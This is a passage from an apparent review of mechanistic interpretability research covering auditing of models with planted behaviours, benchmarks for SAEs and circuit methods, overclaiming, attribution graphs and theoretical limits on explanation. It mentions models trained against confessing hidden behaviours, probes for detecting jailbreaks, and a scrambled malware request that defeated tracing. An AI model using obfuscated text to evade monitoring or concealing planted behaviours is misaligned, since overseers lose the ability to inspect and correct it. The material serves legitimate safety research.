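Success here may not carry over fully to ordinary models. The best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on one group of models taught with documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models taught with conversations and trained more strongly against confessing. If the training method matters this much, behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training could differ just as much from planted ones. Fine-tuning can also leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find. In an ordinary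 model, the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so every guess in a list of ten could be a false alarm. Repeating the test on unmodified models would show how often that happens.

### Benchmarks and simple baselines

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 17% as proposing a new way to evaluate one. Most teams choose their own tests. Benchmarks make results comparable by giving every method the same tasks.

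The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Bau and colleagues published in 2025, has two parts, one of which tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by their importance for tasks such as the indirect-object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the benchmark builds circuits of many sizes from the ranking. A circuit with a fraction k of the connections recovers a share f(k) of the model's performance. One score is the area under f(k), and the other is the area under |1 − f(k)|, where lower is better. A circuit that reaches 120% of the model's performance improves the first score but worsens the second, so the two scores distinguish circuits that perform well from circuits that match the model.

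The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable from a known algorithm, such as the digit to carry in an addition. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches that have the predicted effect. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples of the right answers, did best, while SAE features did no better than individual neurons. In the part on circuits, the best methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep.

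Later in 2025, teams in a public competition improved on these results, partly by combining several circuit methods and by using non-linear maps to find variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network, so a higher score with a non-linear map could come from the map's flexibility rather than from a better method.

SAEBench, also from 2025, is a set of eight measures for SAEs. They include how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how well descriptions of its features predict when those features activate, and how much absorption it shows. Other measures test practical uses, such as detecting a concept with a single feature, or editing a fact so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. In the first comparison, which covered more than 200 SAEs, those that did better on reconstruction and sparsity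 were not reliably better in practical use. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the traditional measures but much better at separating concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues tested several of these measures with SAEs whose features they had kept partly random. These are their headline results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
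|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and keeping others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They conclude that these measures can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the version that came closest on most measures could still learn a great deal. Training could move each direction until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction moved that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with the direction training moves it toward, while two random directions in this model's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

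Stricter versions did worse. When the team froze the directions completely, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. But the SAE with frozen directions still matched the trained one's score of 0.70 for detecting concepts. Among 73,728 features, some will follow almost any concept by chance. The results are therefore strong evidence against concept detection as a measure and weaker evidence against the other measures.

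Learned features can also clearly outperform random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding entries in different collections, such as two medical vocabularies. The score is 1 if the right match ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. On the medical tasks, learned features scored 0.10–0.13 higher than random ones on average. The comparison may somewhat overstate the SAE's advantage, because 11% of the random features were never active in the sample used to set them up.

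### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, compares SAEs with methods that don't use dictionaries. It uses Gemma 2 models for two tasks. In the first, a method must detect whether a text contains a concept. In the second, it must make the model write about the concept while still following an instruction. For the second task, a judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat one word.

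Prompting the model worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best methods for detecting a concept was to subtract the average activation on texts without it from the average on texts with it. SAEs did much worse at both tasks. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on Stanford's website, lists this result among its criticisms of SAEs.

Dana Arad, Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied in 2025 that the choice of features partly explained the poor steering results. Features whose labels describe the texts that activate them often have little effect on the output. When the researchers discarded features with little effect, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that a description of what activates a feature often differs from a description of what the feature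 does to the output.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025 when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training data, such as new jailbreaks. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations did this very well. Probes that used one SAE feature could not fit the training data properly. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of message. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it did not call SAEs useless.

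One reply is that the comparison favours probes, because a probe needs labelled examples and so researchers must already know what they are looking for. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The distinction is reasonable, but *AuditBench* tested discovery, and SAEs gave the auditor little help. Joshi and colleagues offer another defence, based on a separate study in which SAE probes also failed on new kinds of data. They blame training data that did not determine which features should generalise, and see this as a reason to improve how researchers constrain and evaluate SAEs rather than discard them. To support that view, researchers would have to show that better-constrained SAEs beat an ordinary probe on the same task.

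### Do the claims match the evidence?

A sound method does not help if researchers claim more than it can show. Joshi and colleagues judge claims by a ladder of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Probes, SAE features |
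| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Patching, ablation, steering |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would changing them have made it refuse? | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity |

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. If a probe predicts refusal, for example, the activations it reads may not cause the refusal, because an earlier part of the model might affect both.

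The team applied the ladder to 186 claims in 50 papers. For each claim, they compared the rung the method reaches with the rung the wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) went beyond what their method supports, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. The share was highest in papers on circuits (64%) and lowest in papers on practical applications (35%). It was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space does not explain the overclaiming.

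The result depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. The study places "encodes", "represents" and "*the* circuit" on the highest rung because they can suggest that the model depends on the information or that no other circuit exists. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information. The study also places "may encode" on the highest rung. When the team excused the cases that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. The team warns against citing the figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

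The language model Claude Opus 4.5 annotated the papers, picking out the claims and assigning the rungs. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims. Their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the claims, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Both figures are below 0.667, the minimum that the scale's inventor, Klaus Krippendorff, suggested for even tentative conclusions. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found no errors in 84% of them. But the models were probably all trained on many interpretability papers, so they could make the same mistakes in reading them.

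The highest rung is also easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine. A doctor can't observe how a treated patient would have done without the treatment, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only one activation. Joshi and colleagues point out that the researcher must still decide what to hold fixed. If ablating a head causes a backup head to take over, whether the first head counts as necessary depends on whether the researcher lets the backup respond.

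### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to reveal faults that ordinary tests of a model's outputs miss. They argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that this requires claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

A claim is falsifiable if some experiment could prove it wrong. "This feature causes the error" is falsifiable only if researchers say in advance what should and should not happen when they change the feature. Lee and colleagues think many current claims don't meet this standard. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, works on one input but not on a similar one, or has the same effect as changing a different feature. Researchers can then explain away almost any result.

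Reproducibility means finding the same mechanism again in another run and on other inputs. SAE features often don't reappear in another run. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of features had a close match in an SAE trained with a different seed, compared with the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported. The studies used different models, SAEs and matching rules, so the figures are not directly comparable. In the pruning study, properties of the features as a group, such as how many survived when the researchers removed some of the model's weights, were much more stable.

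Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that causes the masculine form might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men, which would not. Distinguishing between these explanations requires sentences unlike those in the training data, such as ones about female doctors and male nurses.

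Prediction is the hardest demand to meet, because researchers would have to say which inputs will make the model fail before anyone has seen it fail on them. Wang and colleagues' prediction that a second mention of Mary would cause GPT-2 to make mistakes is a small example, but someone could have made it without knowing the circuit. In a fairer test, two groups would predict a model's failures, one with the explanation and one with only examples of the model's behaviour, and researchers would count how many each group got right.

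## Do explanations of single answers add up to an explanation of the model?

To predict when a model will fail, researchers need an explanation that holds beyond the cases they have already studied. The most detailed explanations of large models are usually much narrower. An attribution graph, for example, traces how a model produced one token of one answer.

### Building a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method at Anthropic. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas a feature of an ordinary transcoder contributes to only one MLP layer's output. One cross-layer feature can therefore replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. For one prompt, the average path from input to output had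 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

The team replaces the MLP layers with these features to build a replacement model. It doesn't behave exactly like the original, so for each prompt they run the original model, record the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's approximation, and add these differences to the replacement model as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the rescaling steps at their values from that run.

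The error terms guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The correction also fits only that one prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

With attention and rescaling frozen, an earlier feature with strength a contributes a × w to a later feature's input, where w is the weight linking them. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Error terms appear as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs.

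### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

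A graph helps to answer this, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose that a feature promoting "Austin" has a total input of 10. Features for Texas contribute 5, features for naming a capital contribute 3, features for Dallas contribute 1 directly, and an error node contributes 1. Suppose also that the Texas features get 80% of their input from the Dallas features. The Dallas features then supply 10% of the "Austin" feature's input directly and another 40% (80% of 50%) through the Texas features.

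The method adds up influence over all paths, ignoring whether each edge is positive or negative, and prunes the nodes that influence the output least. Typically, this removes 90% of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20%. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes", such as one for Texas.

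In the real graph, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together led to Austin. The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

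The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Some of the other tests are weaker than they look, because each intervention holds the layers before a chosen point at fixed values, which forces features in those layers to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final output.

The tests are also coarser than the graph, because researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the layers where the effect is largest. Ameisen and colleagues tested individual features in a smaller 18-layer model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also made the same changes to the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the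 two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

### How often does the method work?

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgement of a method they built, and they did not choose the prompts at random. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

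Without error terms, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best transcoder on the 18-layer model.

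These errors can block an explanation completely. When the team asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Unusual text like this is hard for a transcoder to reconstruct, and people who want to get around a model's safeguards have good reason to write it.

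Freezing the attention patterns creates another gap in the explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the first "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified B as the correct answer.

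Graphs also omit inactive features, even though their inactivity can matter. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why those features are off. The team found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This worked because they already had a hypothesis. Without one, they would have had tens of millions of other inactive features to consider.

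### What has improved since

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to explain attention patterns. An attention head computes how much to attend to an earlier token by multiplying a vector from the current token (the query) by a vector from the earlier one (the key). If each vector is a sum of features, the product has one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. The largest terms show why the head attends to that token.

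In the Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and inserting those features at a wrong option changed the model's choice.

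The team could not fully trace how the model recognised the correct answer, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. Finding the features that stop a head from attending to a token still takes manual inspection. The method also uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so the steps through MLP layers are no longer simple sums and may apply only to the prompt under study. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead divides the space in which queries and keys interact into a few readable parts.

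Researchers outside Anthropic can now build graphs too. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a public library that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026.

One way to avoid error nodes is to build graphs from the model's own neurons. A graph that includes every neuron leaves nothing out of the MLP layers, but it is far too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons once they discarded weak activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), however, reports that with 10 to 100 active components per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders captured more of the influence on the output than neurons did, but TopK transcoders did not.

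The same paper uses neurons to trace signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B, a larger model than those tested with the public library. But a language model first filtered out neurons that didn't seem related to apology or distress, so the resulting graph can show how the remaining neurons interact but can't reveal an unexpected cause.

### From one prompt to all prompts

In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The graphs for addition contain features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Other researchers, studying many sums together, found evidence of a structure that the graphs don't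 show, in which models arrange numbers along a helix and add by rotation, much like the dial in the digit-adding network.

One could instead study the fixed weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. For two features, this weight is the dot product of what the earlier one writes to the residual stream and what the later one reads from it. But 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and many have large weights only because their directions happen to overlap. If two features are never active together, the weight between them has no effect on the model.

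Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the average strength of the earlier feature when the later one is active, counting cases more heavily when the later feature is strong. If the two are never active together, the result is zero. This removes many meaningless connections but also some important ones. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the connection between them is lost.

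The approach worked well for addition. The team ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for answers ending in 5. But the team at first mislabelled some features, such as a "6 + 9" feature that they thought detected sums ending in 5. They could correct these labels because they could check every possible input, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

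Results from a narrow set of prompts may also not hold for other text. Researchers found that attention heads can behave quite differently on varied text than on a specific dataset. In response, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads, in 2026.

### Why 99% may not be enough

Suppose that researchers had an account of a whole model that was right about 99% of tokens. If its errors were independent, the chance that it was right throughout a 1,000-token answer would be

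0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. To be right throughout half of such answers, it would have to be right about 99.93% of tokens.

Real errors would not be independent, because tokens in the same answer share a subject, a language and a line of reasoning. An account that explains 99% of tokens correctly might fail on every token of 1% of answers, perhaps those in a language it did not cover, and explain the other 99% without error. Or it might make exactly ten errors in every 1,000-token answer and never explain a whole answer correctly. Researchers therefore have to test an account on whole answers to learn how well it explains them.

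Rare inputs are harder to test. If an account passes on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, since an account that bad would pass all the tests about 5% of the time. At that rate, a model that answers 100 million prompts a day would give about 30,000 answers daily that the account fails to explain. Random testing also provides little evidence about prompts designed to be unusual, such as the scrambled request for malware.

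### Long reasoning

Many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A graph of the final token treats all the earlier tokens as fixed input. If a model has just written "so the total is 42", the graph may show only that the model copied 42 from that line.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links tokens instead of features. The method splits each new token's dependence among the prompt and all earlier output, in shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the results, as in the Dallas example, to show how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. Across several models and datasets, this made such attributions more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%.

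*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* presents a method that treats whole stretches of text as units and runs more than 130 times faster than earlier methods, which also tended to attribute answers to the model's own reasoning instead of the original prompt. Both methods can find which sentence in a long document led to an answer, but they don't explain how the model used it, so researchers would still need feature graphs for the important steps.

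### A web agent that invents buttons

AI agents add another complication, because their actions change what they see next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that browses live websites. The agent had to choose each action from a list, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into an unlisted search box when it could have clicked "Shop".

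A linear probe could often predict these errors before the agent wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid action, it would rate the invented one as more likely to be an error about 80% of the time. Steering the model along a direction found by a probe fixed up to 85% of invented actions and broke 7% of valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, steering would fix about 574 invented actions and break about 98 valid ones. However, an action counts as valid if it appears on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task.

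The probe's success did not explain the errors. When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering much less effective. The direction therefore seems to reflect the format as well as the error.

Attempts to find the responsible components were less successful. The best of many combinations of changes amplified all the attention heads in one layer and halved the output of three MLP layers. It fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Disrupting single components could make the agent invent actions, but these were often meaningless strings of characters, unlike the plausible search boxes it invented without intervention.

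Patching was difficult because it needs two runs that differ in one controlled way. The researchers tried to create such pairs by deleting the action that the agent had correctly chosen from its list. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged too much after one step to compare usefully. The agent's source of information also varied. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, so it could recover that element from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

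An SAE trained on ordinary text did not help either, because the features that best separated invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suggest training SAEs on records of agents at work, since features for pursuing a goal or choosing a tool may be rare in ordinary text.

The study covers one fairly small model and one kind of error, and its SAE test covered a single layer. It reports no attribution graph of an invented action, so its results are only indirect evidence about that method. But a graph would have some of the same problems, since it would explain one token in one step, while the cause might be several pages earlier.

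### Can AI do the analysis?

Explaining a model's answer to even a short prompt can take a lot of work. Ameisen and colleagues say that even their simplified graphs take considerable time and effort to understand. If a person needed two hours per graph, studying a separate graph for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group the features into supernodes. On standard automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, it formed a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97. But a language model can infer Texas from a question that mentions Dallas, so it might form the expected group from weak evidence. Giving it the same question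 with features from an unrelated prompt would show how often this happens.

Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs of text from Wikipedia and had another model flag the interesting ones for people to review. This would save a great deal of work, but one 1,000-token answer alone needs that many graphs. Reviewers would also miss any mechanism that the second model did not flag.

*ADAG* (2026) relies less on existing descriptions. It groups features by the parts of the input that activate them and the outputs they promote across a set of prompts, before describing each group in words. The groups are therefore less likely to be determined by a familiar interpretation of the prompt.

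Checking an AI's explanations is harder than producing them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gives several reasons to distrust the obvious test, which is to compare them with explanations written by researchers. An agent's conclusions can vary considerably from one run to the next, and researchers often have no explanation they know to be correct. An agent may also match the researchers' explanation because it remembers a published answer, as GPT-5 did with the indirect-object circuit.

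Interventions are a better check because they test an explanation against the model. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, for example, sets out a plan to check an automated method by ablating features, steering, and making transfers between circuits. Its evidence so far comes from short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, and it makes no claim about long reasoning or larger models. Researchers could also have an agent study one set of prompts and then predict the effects of interventions on prompts it has not seen. This would test whether the agent's explanations hold beyond single answers, although only for the kinds of prompt in the test.

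## Is a complete and readable explanation possible in principle?

Better tools and AI assistants might eventually overcome the practical problems of scale, but they could not produce an explanation that is mathematically impossible. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that the following four conditions cannot all hold:

- The AI works in a complex environment, where no short program could produce the right answers.
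- The AI performs well.
- People can read the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour.

They conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness, and that regulators should assume explanations of AI will always be incomplete.

### The inequality behind the theorem

The proof needs a way to measure each condition. Suzuki and Wang use Kolmogorov complexity to measure the complexity of the environment. The complexity of an answer y to a question x, written C(y | x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than the digits.

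The measure of performance is perplexity. If the AI gives the right answer a probability of Q(y | x), its perplexity on that answer is 1/Q(y | x). The theorem uses the logarithm of this number. An AI that gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 and a log perplexity of 3 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 has a log perplexity of 0.

An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible answer, to any precision. Readability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead. They argue that a very long explanation is always unreadable, though a short one may be unreadable too.

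Let e be a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to question x. If it has |e| characters of at most L bits each, then

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the question or the answer. If the answer is complex, either the AI predicts it badly or the explanation is long. The same inequality holds on average over many questions.

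The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer. Anyone with the explanation can compute the AI's probabilities and use them to give each possible answer a code, with shorter codes for likelier answers. The code for y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation, this code and some fixed decoding instructions together form a program that prints y. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y, so this program must be at least that long.

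### How long an explanation does the bound force?

The theorem doesn't require a very long explanation for a single answer. A program can always contain the answer and print it, so C(y | x) can't be much greater than the length of the answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens has about 4,000 characters, or 28,000 bits at 7 bits per character. Even if these characters were random and the AI predicted them with certainty, the theorem would require an explanation of only about 4,000 characters. Reading that takes less than four minutes at the speed Suzuki and Wang use.

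Ordinary text is much more predictable. If a short program can compress the answer to 2 bits per character, and the AI's log perplexity is 0.8 bits per character, the total difference is 4,800 bits, so the explanation needs about 680 characters, or one paragraph. The true figure could be lower, because c is negative and a better program might compress the answer further. Nobody can calculate the complexity of real language, but Suzuki and Wang infer that it is high, since programs could not write good text before large language models.

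An explanation that covers every question must be at least about as long as the explanation of the hardest answer. Applying the same proof to many questions together gives a much higher bound. Suppose a model can state the birthdays of 100 million people. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits, and no short program could compute them from the names. A completely faithful explanation would therefore need about 850 million bits, or 120 million characters, which would take 77 days to read without a break.

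The theorem can also cover a model's internal states if one counts them as part of its output, which could raise the bound a great deal. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, the residual stream alone takes about 2 million bits per token. But few researchers would expect an explanation to give the exact value of every activation.

### Must an explanation contain every fact?

One explanation of the birthday model might be that its early layers recognise a name, its MLP layers look up a date stored for that name, and its attention heads copy the date to the output. Suzuki and Wang would not count this as completely faithful, since nobody could work out a birthday from it. It could still be true, and a researcher with the weights could use it to find or change any birthday. Similarly, people understand how a phone book works without knowing the numbers in it.

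The theorem rules out a short explanation that could replace the model, but not one that people use alongside it. Whether the second kind would be enough depends on how cleanly the model separates its facts from its general rules. Birthdays are easy to separate, but much of what a language model knows may be more like the digit-adding network's error on 9 + 9, an exception that changes how a rule applies. Knowing which words are rude in which company is an example, and an explanation that leaves it out will make wrong predictions. Nobody has measured how much of a large model's knowledge is of each kind.

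Requiring an explanation to be short is also stricter than requiring it to be readable. Suzuki and Wang point out that a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, while a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year. People could still look up the parts they need in a long explanation with a good index, as they do with an encyclopedia, but no single person could check all of it.

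Suzuki and Wang leave approximately faithful explanations to future work, but their proof also limits these, because it uses only the probabilities that the explanation supplies. If those probabilities differ from the AI's, the inequality still holds with the explanation's probabilities in place of Q. A short approximate explanation must therefore predict complex answers badly, even when the AI predicts them well.

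### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A short explanation may exist but be too hard to find. A network with 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ subsets of neurons, so nobody can test them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked when a more efficient search could avoid testing every subset.

Many of the tasks they studied are NP-complete. For such a problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult. These are some of the results for multilayer perceptrons:

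| Task | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Probably harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons to patch that produces a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains one neuron known to be essential | Fast | Unknown |
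| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and not on another | Fast | Unknown |

The hard tasks remain hard even for networks with only a few layers, and even if the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one. Méloux and colleagues counted all the circuits that work in tiny networks, but this too is intractable in general.

The fourth task is fast because one can remove neurons in any order until the output changes, then put the last one back. That neuron is essential to the circuit that remains, but many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automatic method, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect, tends to find circuits of this kind. That would help explain the unnecessary connections researchers have found in some published circuits.

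These results apply to the worst case, which includes networks designed to encode a difficult puzzle. Sudoku on grids of any size is also NP-complete, yet people regularly solve the ones in newspapers. Training might likewise produce networks whose circuits are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That evidence is weak, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. For the NP-complete tasks, they suggest translating them into a standard logic problem that existing software often solves well.

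*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows only with roughly the square of the number of places researchers examine in the model. This is consistent with the hardness results because the method does not have to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the output. Researchers may not need the smallest circuit to understand a behaviour, but they do need to know whether the circuit they have found is right. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is one attempt to find circuits with provable guarantees.

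### Explanations as short proofs

The most direct way to prove how often a model is right is to run it on every possible input. This requires a great deal of computation but no understanding of the model. Someone who understands the model should be able to skip most inputs, so a better explanation should allow a shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

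The transformers have one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The team trained 151 of them, and on average they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The team found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is 1 lower, and then copies what it attends to. If the list contains both 63 and 40, almost all the attention goes to 63.

A proof in this study consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy can never be lower. Because the program has the weights, the explanation does not need to contain everything the model has stored. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof uses the worst case. A proof's length is the number of arithmetic steps the program takes.

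| What the proof uses | Arithmetic steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries every input) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths, and how attention rises with the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first. It works because, in a model this simple, researchers need to check only lists with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on lists such as [5, 5, 63, 40] and [20, 20, 63, 40], it must also be right on [5, 20, 63, 40].

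The third proof is even shorter, but it guarantees only 70% accuracy, while the models are right 99.9% of the time. The gap comes from parts of the computation that the explanation treats as noise. Among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee was higher for models that matched the explanation more closely, so the gap measures how faithful the explanation is.

Small errors are a serious problem for this approach. If a hundred unexplained parts each push an output up or down by 1 at random, their total effect is usually about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, some facts about a network's reliability may have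 no compact proof. Gross and colleagues suggest future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst ones.

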